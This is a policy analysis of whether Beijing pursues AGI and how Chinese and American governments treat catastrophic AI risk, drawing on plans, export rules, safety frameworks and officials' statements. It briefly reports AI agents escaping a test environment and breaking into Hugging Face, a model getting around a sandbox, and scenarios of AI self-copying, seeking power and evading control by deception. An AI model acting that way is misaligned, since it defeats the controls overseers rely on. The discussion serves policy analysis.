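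Chan concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as a break in human history. He compares AI Plus with the Internet Plus initiative of 2015 and remarks that nobody "won" the internet. But the AI Plus document opens with grander claims. The State Council expects AI to reshape how people work and live, bring a revolutionary leap in the productive forces and deeply change the relations of production (促进生产力革命性跃迁和生产关系深层次变革). In Marxist theory, such changes carry a society from one historical era to the next. Chinese officials use this vocabulary freely, and it may be mostly ceremonial, but taken literally it describes an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Beijing may well expect transformative AI without having any special interest in AGI.

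Chan notes that Chinese policy documents give dates for the adoption of AI but none for a sudden take-off in its abilities. Chinese executives also make more cautious forecasts than executives at American companies, such as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who said in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A senior DeepSeek researcher did warn that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years, but Chan considered such a warning "rare".

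His evidence on advantage is thinner. He writes that people in China seem to think the country could quickly catch up if the United States reached AGI first, and quotes two speakers at a conference at Tsinghua University. One of them, Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, said Chinese teams can rapidly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works. The Politburo may agree, but Yao doesn't speak for it.

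In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Will Rinehart (2025) argues that Chinese policymakers care far more about adopting AI than about AGI. This is his answer to Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who asked a panel in Washington why AI had not already done more to destabilise relations with China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard how American laboratories expected AI to transform the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". The panel largely left the question unanswered. Rinehart cites ChinaTalk's observation that most delegates to the legislature's 2024 session saw AGI as a distant goal, whereas some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" the year before. Beijing's calm is weak evidence for this by itself, since a leader who found the American lead intolerable might keep quiet while trying to close it.

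China's spending and regulation suggest more strongly that Beijing is not racing to build AGI. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk's Skeptic compares this with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American project to build data centres, and points out that the Chinese money would also go to robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 and then waited months for a licence to open it to the public. A government that thought a few months could decide the race would probably have let Baidu launch sooner. ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won, because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, though it warned that the debate reflected the situation in early 2025.

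### The case that AGI is a state goal

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, treats the phrase in the 2017 plan that Chan considers a passing mention as the start of a trend. It argues that AGI progressed steadily from a long-term research aim to the subject of local programmes and then, by 2025, to an explicit national goal. It also argues that Beijing can pursue both AGI and adoption, because adoption earns money and political support while frontier research leads towards AGI.

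Much of this argument rests on texts that don't mention AGI. Jamestown says that Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used". It quotes the 2017 plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities", but generalisation is an ordinary aim in machine learning, and means that a model works on data it wasn't trained on. It also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials discussed "general large models and industry-specific large models" (通用大模型和行业专用大模型). *People's Daily* drew the same contrast in 2023, between AI for many tasks and AI for one. If such language counts as evidence of an AGI programme, it is hard to imagine a Chinese document on advanced AI that would count as evidence against one.

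Jamestown's evidence about institutions is much better. In 2020 Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, or BIGAI. The city and two national ministries backed it. According to BIGAI's brochure, it opened a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023. The next year it released Tong Tong, an AI in the form of a little girl, which it describes as the world's first general intelligent agent. Beijing's city government included Tong Tong in its annual work report. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in several branches of AGI, including embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it, and brain-inspired AI, which borrows from neuroscience.

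*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou 2025), a CSET paper, describes how the embodied route is supposed to work. A large language model learns mainly from a fixed stock of text. Zhu's group instead wants to give an AI values that motivate it to explore, place it in a real environment or a close simulation, and let it learn from the results of its actions. Two state-backed groups are trying this in Wuhan. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei, supplies AI services to the city's factories and businesses. The other, led by Peking University with Zhu as its chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a society of millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to test policies and monitor crowd movements, and its builders hope the AI will become more general as it learns from the city. In January 2025 the National Natural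 Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, included such simulations in its guide to AGI research.

In a separate article, CSET used this research to respond to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who had praised China for concentrating on applications. CSET said China was pursuing both applications and AGI, and was trying several routes to AGI at once. It listed Tan Tieniu among the scientists who think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. In 2018, Tan had told China's legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase.

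The work in Wuhan weakens one of the sceptics' arguments. If state laboratories are betting on methods that need fewer chips than giant language models, a shortage of giant clusters doesn't show that the state is indifferent to AGI. But Hannas and colleagues go too far when they call AGI China's "national goal" and say that the two countries are in a race to build it. They show that several public bodies fund researchers who want to build AGI. The director of an AGI institute has good reason to present its aim as the nation's, and a city that wants investment has good reason to put AGI in the name of a project. None of this shows that the Politburo expects AGI soon, or that it would give up much to build it first. Treating AI in factories as a step towards AGI is also a problem, because almost any use of AI could then count as part of an AGI programme.

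### What company heads want, and who hears them

Chinese executives talk about AGI much more openly than officials do. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, in 2024. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In the autumn of 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba said that the industry regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would later become a superintelligence capable of improving itself. Alibaba had promised about $52 billion for computing over three years, more than all its capital spending of the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon spent in 2024. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), describes building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and feeding the results of its actions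 back into the model.

Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. Executives who want AGI may mean something modest by it. Alvin Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that Chinese laboratories defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

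These ideas have reached the leadership. Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. Yan Junjie of MiniMax, another founder who talks openly about AGI, attended a meeting with Li a year later. Graylin reports that the state owned part of DeepSeek by mid-2026. So if leaders leave AGI out of their speeches, it is probably not because they haven't heard of it.

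It is unclear whether the founders have persuaded anyone. Liang's meeting with Li was reportedly about the draft of the government's annual work report, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic looked for signs of Liang's influence in the finished version. That version included AI Plus, which had been in the previous year's report, and passages on applying large models and on AI phones and computers. The Skeptic also thought the meeting with Xi was mainly a signal of support for private business, because hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD had the best seats.

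Chan doubts that Beijing is secretly racing to build AGI, because a government hiding such a programme would probably stop the country's most famous executives from talking about AGI in public. That is a good argument that Beijing isn't hiding the goal, but it might let companies discuss AGI and still keep its own spending secret.

### The Five-Year Plan

A month after Chan's essay, the government released its 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy until 2030. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the plan promotes multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents and embodied AI, and that under it the government would even "explore" the development of AGI. Chan's claim that AGI is missing from national policy therefore needs correcting.

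The translation problem arises here too, but this time the context favours reading the term as AGI. By 2026 general-purpose AI was on hundreds of millions of Chinese phones, and it would be odd for planners to "explore" something the country was already using. But "explore" is a cautious word. The planners also use it for very large computing clusters, and they make far more definite commitments elsewhere. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the forum, called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thought it equally telling that they existed.

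Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its 2021 predecessor, so AI as a whole has become much more important to Beijing. According to its table of contents, the plan's main AI provisions are in a part on building a "Digital China", with chapters on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, on applying the technology widely, and on keeping its development orderly. An August article in China Electronics News (2026) told the industry that the core of the plan's AI Plus policy was to be led by applications (以应用为导向). The plan gives officials many instructions about adoption and very few about AGI.

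### Three tests of behaviour

Because statements are ambiguous and easy to make, Chan proposes watching for three actions. If Beijing were racing to AGI, it would import as many Nvidia chips as possible, gather the country's computing power in one place, and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 it was doing none of these things.

The first test is Beijing's response to the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip that Washington had agreed to sell to China. Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. This is fairly credible evidence of Beijing's beliefs, because the government gave up computing power that Chinese laboratories wanted. But it is better evidence of when Beijing expects AGI than of whether it is trying to build it. A leader who expected AGI in two years would take the chips, while one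 who expected it in fifteen might refuse them to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports have also turned out to hold Chinese laboratories back less than they seemed to. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners abroad. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed to make this kind of arrangement easier. Chinese companies could get automatic licences to export restricted technology to computing centres that they build and run overseas, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted by Xinhua. Beijing can protect Huawei at home while letting its laboratories train elsewhere, so by late 2026 the import limits were weaker evidence than they had been in February that it was not racing to build artificial general intelligence.

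Little has changed on centralised computing. China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, by one estimate that ChinaTalk cites. That is enough in principle for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered among many smaller data centres. ChinaTalk's Skeptic blames this on a lack of belief in AGI, since nobody was willing to bet on pulling the chips together. Local politics is at least as good an explanation. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet their targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The Five-Year Plan calls for a national network to send work to underused centres, which would reduce waste but wouldn't by itself create a machine for training AGI. Beijing has taken a stake in DeepSeek, and Triolo expects it to help allocate the output of China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. Chan was looking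 for a bigger step, in which Beijing would take over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent.

Open release has changed most. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026), a Reuters report, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. But when Graylin asked the heads of laboratories in Shanghai later that month, they reported no government pressure to close their models. He offered three explanations: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move away from openness.

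The rules the ministry proposed on 16 October support the third explanation. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains, and technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. Companies that wanted to open-source a restricted technology could get an automatic licence.

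These exemptions are hard to reconcile with a belief that the leading models are about to give their owner a decisive advantage. Beijing seems to have a more immediate worry. Two of Reuters' sources said that officials were deeply concerned about Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and the October bans include AI that writes and alters malicious code. But if the rules take effect as drafted, even automatic licences will give the ministry a procedure it could later use to block open releases of restricted technology, one more convenient than any it had in February.

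Then, on 16 November, Alibaba launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, the trained numbers others need to run the model themselves. This was a return to Alibaba's usual practice for the Max line, in which Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first and only earlier model with open weights, according to a post on the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the change look larger than it is. Alibaba plans to open the smaller Qwen4 models.

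Heads of Chinese laboratories had already told Graylin in July that Alibaba kept some models closed for business reasons. That is plausible, because a company that sells access to its best model loses customers if they can run it themselves. But Alibaba had also attended the ministry's meetings on limiting foreign access, so official pressure is also possible. If the ministry refused a licence to a company that wanted to publish its best model, especially a model with no obvious use in hacking or defence, that would be much better evidence that Beijing's beliefs had changed.

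## How seriously does Chinese policy treat catastrophic risk from AI?

Rules are better evidence of what a government fears than speeches, because officials have to enforce them and companies have to pay to comply. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) calls China's domestic rules for AI services unusually well developed, especially on political censorship and monitoring. A company has to register a public chatbot before opening it, which is why Baidu waited months for its licence in 2023. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of the binding rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

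The newer rules continue in the same direction. In July 2026 regulators turned to AI ethics, agents and chatbots that imitate people. The lawyer Sarah Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the common principle is that AI should assist people rather than harm, deceive or exploit them. According to Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), state bodies were also building a safety benchmark for large models that month, but it targeted data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

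Chinese policy addresses catastrophic risk from AI mainly in guidance, plans and drafts. Chinese guidance often turns into rules, so these documents are worth reading closely, but very little in them binds developers today.

### The safety framework

China's fullest policy treatment of catastrophic AI risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released the first version in September 2024. The CAC, which Sheehan and Singer rank above every other Chinese regulator in this field, guided the work. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that future AI will obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, calls this China's first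 explicit scenario for a future loss of control.

In the second version, from September 2025, the scenario begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and the drafters added the principle "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Kyle Chan found no date for a sudden take-off in Chinese policy documents. The framework's drafters evidently think a take-off is possible, but they treat it as something to guard against rather than forecast.

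Two commentaries on the second version go further than its text. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote that the new version had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025). Neither man speaks for the Politburo, but the CAC is unlikely to publish a commentary on its own framework that it thinks is wrong.

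The drafters warn of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They fear that terrorists could get this knowledge from AI systems that look up documents as they answer, and they want developers to keep sensitive material out of the training data. "Loss of control" here means that dangerous knowledge gets out, which can happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. The phrase is generally used loosely in Chinese. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of it for AI, and distinguishes between a thing no longer working as people want and people losing the ability to manage it.

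To deal with AI that disobeys, the drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These would help with a malfunctioning system that its operators can still reach, but would be much less useful in the drafters' own scenario, because an AI that has copied itself elsewhere keeps running after someone switches off the original.

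The framework covers nearly thirty risks but is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Some of the standards that TC260 planned after the first version, on labeling AI-generated content, have already taken effect.

### Emergency plans, standards and agents

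China's national emergency response plan, which the leadership revised in February 2025, lists AI safety risks among the hazards that officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. It directs ministries and local governments but places no duty on AI developers, and it doesn't describe how people might lose control of AI. Still, the plan makes it somewhat more likely that someone in Beijing would be responsible for responding if that happened.

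Standards could eventually apply directly to developers. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by the system's level of intelligence, what it does and how widely people use it. Grading by intelligence matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones, because regulators could use it to demand more of them whatever their purpose. Other Chinese standards already allow, but do not require, developers to commission outside safety assessments, and envisage outside bodies testing and auditing open models.

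On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two economic ministries issued guidelines on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents them as part of the AI Plus policy. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the guidelines list "loss of operational control" last, after risks including data poisoning, privacy leaks and tampering with algorithms. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026), the CAC singled out the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised operation and malfunction. Under the guidelines, users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

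According to Reuters, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the translation, however, that passage is in a chapter on building up the industry and reads more like a research goal than a duty. The guidelines are firmer in sensitive sectors, where regulators will decide which uses to allow and can impose registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, they rely mostly on companies assessing themselves. Because strictness depends on where an agent works, one capable of breaking out of an office network might face lighter rules than a mediocre one that helps a judge.

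Geopolitechs notes that the guidelines don't put catastrophe at the centre, and attributes this to many Chinese experts' view that American stories about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, these experts argue, people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. This is a serious argument, but events since May have weakened it. In July agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, at the UK AI Security Institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, a sealed test environment that is the kind of hard limit these experts rely on.

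In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the CAC proposed a global initiative on making agents from different countries work together. The proposal is a nonbinding invitation. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* gives the proposal's safeguards as cybersecurity, ethical requirements, protection of human dignity and clearer rules for moving data across borders, a list that does not include loss of control.

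### The safety association

The UK AI Security Institute and a similar American centre in the Commerce Department are part of their governments, while China's counterpart is a network of research bodies called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others formed the association and presented it at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Its members can do research, publish tests and meet their foreign counterparts, but the association can't order a company to hand over a model or stop a launch.

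The British institute also lacked such power at first and relied on companies' consent. The bigger difference is independence. The strongest tester in the Chinese network, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, runs hundreds of benchmarks on its OpenCompass platform, but it also builds and sells its own models, so Alibaba or DeepSeek might reasonably hesitate to show it an unreleased model. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision.

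Triolo is nevertheless impressed by how fast this network is growing. Shanghai is building the testing infrastructure, while institutes in Beijing work on which risks to test for. One of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has produced ForesightSafety Bench, a benchmark that includes autonomous agents and catastrophic risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI body would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. China has since founded that body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it concentrates on training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it seems unlikely to take over model testing.

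### What developers do

Chinese companies publish very little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

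The percentage makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The nine companies made 857 releases, an average of about one every three weeks for each company, and many of these must have been small variants that few companies anywhere would test separately. A company may also test in private. But however many releases warranted separate testing, the nine companies together published a safety result by launch day only nine times in almost six years.

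The priorities of leading Chinese laboratories fit this record. Alvin Graylin found in July that they generally treat safety as a matter of following the rules, already consider those rules a burden, and give loss of control almost no priority. Several people told him that American chip controls make safety worse by leaving laboratories with less computing power for tests. A chip shortage may explain why a company runs few tests, but not why it would keep quiet about tests it has already run.

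Moonshot did more than the rules required when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking probably depends too heavily on general programming skill for this kind of filtering to do much more. On 4 November the company published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the missing material. The second safety framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it proposes is to assess the flaws of such models more carefully.

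Moonshot still gave up some performance for safety, though no published rule required it to. That sacrifice is some evidence that Moonshot takes safety seriously, but it was small, and it was made by a company rather than the Chinese government.

### Three explanations

Chinese officials talk about AI safety more than they used to. They may be worried about catastrophe, want to lead the world in governing AI, or have found a respectable reason to tighten control at home. Each motive should lead to different behaviour.

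| If the main motive is | Funding would go to | Mandatory tests would cover | Open models would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real concern | Research on keeping advanced AI under control | Weapons knowledge, hacking and escape | A ban on release above some level of danger |
| Global leadership | International bodies and training abroad | Little, since voluntary standards attract more partners | Few limits, because open models win friends |
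| Domestic control | Monitoring and filtering | Political content and data | Strict rules for services in China, few for downloads abroad |

Funding slightly favours the leadership explanation, mostly because spending on leadership is easier to see. When Xi opened the World AI Conference, he promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Public money also supports safety research at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on how to interpret models and make them trustworthy. But the laboratory builds models too, so we can't tell from its budget how much the state spends on keeping AI under control.

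China's testing requirements are what we would expect if its policy were driven by domestic control, not by real concern about catastrophic risk. Companies have to satisfy regulators about political content, but no instrument described above requires them to check whether a model can escape, hack or help someone build a weapon. That may change, as Kendra Schaefer predicted in July. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, said China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

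The draft export rules of October 2026 are the closest China has come to limiting open models. They would let Beijing restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, or certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed that size. Chan Ho-Him (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the commerce ministry said the measures would prevent misuse and ensure "that AI remains under human control". An export list has legal force once the government adopts it, so Xi's theme of human control is now being used to justify rules that could bind companies.

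The design of the rules doesn't suggest much fear of runaway AI, however. They cover only exports, though a model that might escape its operators would be as dangerous in China as abroad. Companies could get automatic licences for open releases. By 22 October, six days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same revision covers solar and biomedical technology, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes it as part of the ministry's routine management of technology trade.

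The desire to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands, which none of the three explanations covers, accounts for most of this. Beijing had acted on that motive in the spring. China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes that it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, just over two weeks before publishing the guidelines on agents. In July, Rebecca Arcesati asked in DigiChina whether the talk of limiting open models came from worry about misaligned AI or about leaking know-how. The October draft suggests that the worry is mostly about know-how.

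Domestic control is also a poor explanation for limits on open models. Webster doubts that Beijing fears dissidents using these models. Chinese platforms check users' identities, the models are trained to observe some political limits, and running the best ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds, though they hadn't done so by August. A month later the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Chen's fear seems real, but it is about hackers using foreign AI.

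The leadership explanation does not fit the safety framework well. The framework's drafters published an English translation, and they say the first version was meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the CAC released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week, and at the UN a week later, China promoted a different plan, for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. If the government only wanted to impress foreigners, it probably would not have put its most alarming passages in a document meant mainly for a domestic audience.

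So some of the concern is probably real, and it is strongest among the specialists who write these documents. That would also explain why Triolo and Graylin came back from the same conference with different impressions. Triolo spent much of his time on the safety institutes and thought China's safety community should now be taken seriously. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He expects proposals about AI escaping human control to make no progress with the authorities, but thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have a better chance.

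The risk-grading standard that TC260 began work on in 2025 could show whether Chinese policy on catastrophic risk is changing. The standard would oblige Alibaba and DeepSeek to act on the specialists' worries if its final version required tests for escape or weapons knowledge once a model reached a certain level of intelligence, but not if the top grade depended only on whether an agent was used in a bank or a court.

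## What have American presidents and their officials believed?

In October 2016 Barack Obama's science advisers wrote in a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that they agreed with most private experts that AGI was at least decades away. Obama told *Wired* that autumn that he had asked his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hackers.

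By early 2025 some people who had worked in the White House thought AGI was a few years away. There is little public evidence that Joe Biden or Donald Trump ever agreed with them, though both were determined to stay ahead of China.

### Biden and his advisers

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the thinking behind the chip export controls in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before they appeared. He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the tools to make them, without a licence. It said such chips help China's armed forces plan and decide faster, design weapons and monitor the population. It did not cite AGI as a reason, and ChatGPT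 was not released until almost eight weeks later.

The controls cost American companies sales, so the officials who imposed them evidently thought that computing power would matter a great deal to national power and that a long lead was worth much more than a short one. This doesn't show that they expected AGI, because someone who expected only better missiles and faster code-breaking would have thought the same.

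Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is better evidence of what officials believed about the danger. It required companies to tell the government about safety tests on their largest models. Its definition of a risky model included one that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", which is what AI researchers mean by loss of control. The order came nearly three years before Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai. But this was one phrase in a very long order, and it may not reflect Biden's own beliefs, since presidents don't write the definitions in their orders.

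On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25. It directed the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, to test at least two frontier models before release if their developers agreed. The institute was to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. Most predictions of a sudden leap to superintelligence rely on AI that builds better AI, so the drafters thought this plausible enough to test for. The memorandum never used the term AGI. When Sullivan presented it, he said that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve and that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities.

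Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, was much more definite, but only after leaving office. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he disliked the term AGI but thought systems that fit it would arrive in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He expected them to bring large economic, military and intelligence benefits, and considered American leadership essential. He also thought it reasonable to foresee the technology without yet having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. Klein called the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", which overstates what one former adviser said, even one who had been at the centre of AI policy.

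Biden told the UN in September 2024 that the next two to ten years would bring more technological change than the previous fifty. In his farewell address in January 2025, he called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and said that America, not China, must lead in developing it. So he seems to have expected transformative AI fairly soon. But he listed dangers to rights, privacy, work and national security, and didn't speak of machines matching people. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain and had come away with more to worry about. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that he was aware of the idea that people could lose control of AI.

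A week before Biden left office, his administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to most of the world and restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule angered Nvidia and several friendly governments, and a government that regarded AI as an ordinary industry would have been unlikely to issue it. But companies did not have to comply until May 2025, so Trump would have faced most of the consequences, and his officials withdrew the rule two days before the deadline. The rule is therefore weaker evidence of what Biden's officials believed than it would be if they had expected to face those consequences themselves.

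### 2025: a race that did not depend on AGI

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three weeks later, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also said that AI would make workers more productive, not replace them, which is hard to reconcile with an expectation of AGI.

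By May, Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He was willing to discuss the danger, but the rivalry with China made him doubt that anything could be done about it.

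The administration's main policy statement in 2025 was the AI Action Plan, released in July. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the plan had three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy. The plan said that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance at the same time, which is about as clear a forecast of transformative AI as any government has published.

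The plan does not mention AGI. It measures success by the size of the American AI industry and the number of countries using its products, and a country can lead on both without any machine reaching human level. The plan does address some of the dangers seriously. It calls for research into how models work and how to control them, and for government tests of frontier models for hacking and weapons risks, but it proposes no new duties for developers.

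David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, rejected the AGI story. In a post in August 2025 he wrote that "doomer" narratives had assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models were clustering at similar levels, companies kept overtaking each other and models were becoming more specialised. He was denying two of the four beliefs, that AGI would arrive suddenly and that the first company to build it would dominate. His evidence described the market in the summer of 2025, and one company could still pull ahead if it automated its research before the others.

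Yet Sacks was as keen as anyone to beat China. He judged the race by market share, and thought America would win if most of the world used American chips and models. Trump had talked about 5G, the mobile network standard, in a similar way. In April 2019 he said that America had to win the race to 5G, though nobody thought it would become smarter than people or escape their control.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Trump's officials both talked of a race with China, but only OpenAI explicitly aimed to build AGI. Foreign readers could easily miss this distinction. A Chinese analyst who missed it would conclude that Washington was racing to superintelligence, which is the fear that Paul Triolo attributed to Chinese leaders.

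### Two presidential documents from June 2026

Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026. The first, signed on 2 June, was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this arrangement authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

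The administration seems to have argued over this. Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony hours before it was due, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and quietly signed the weaker version less than two weeks later.

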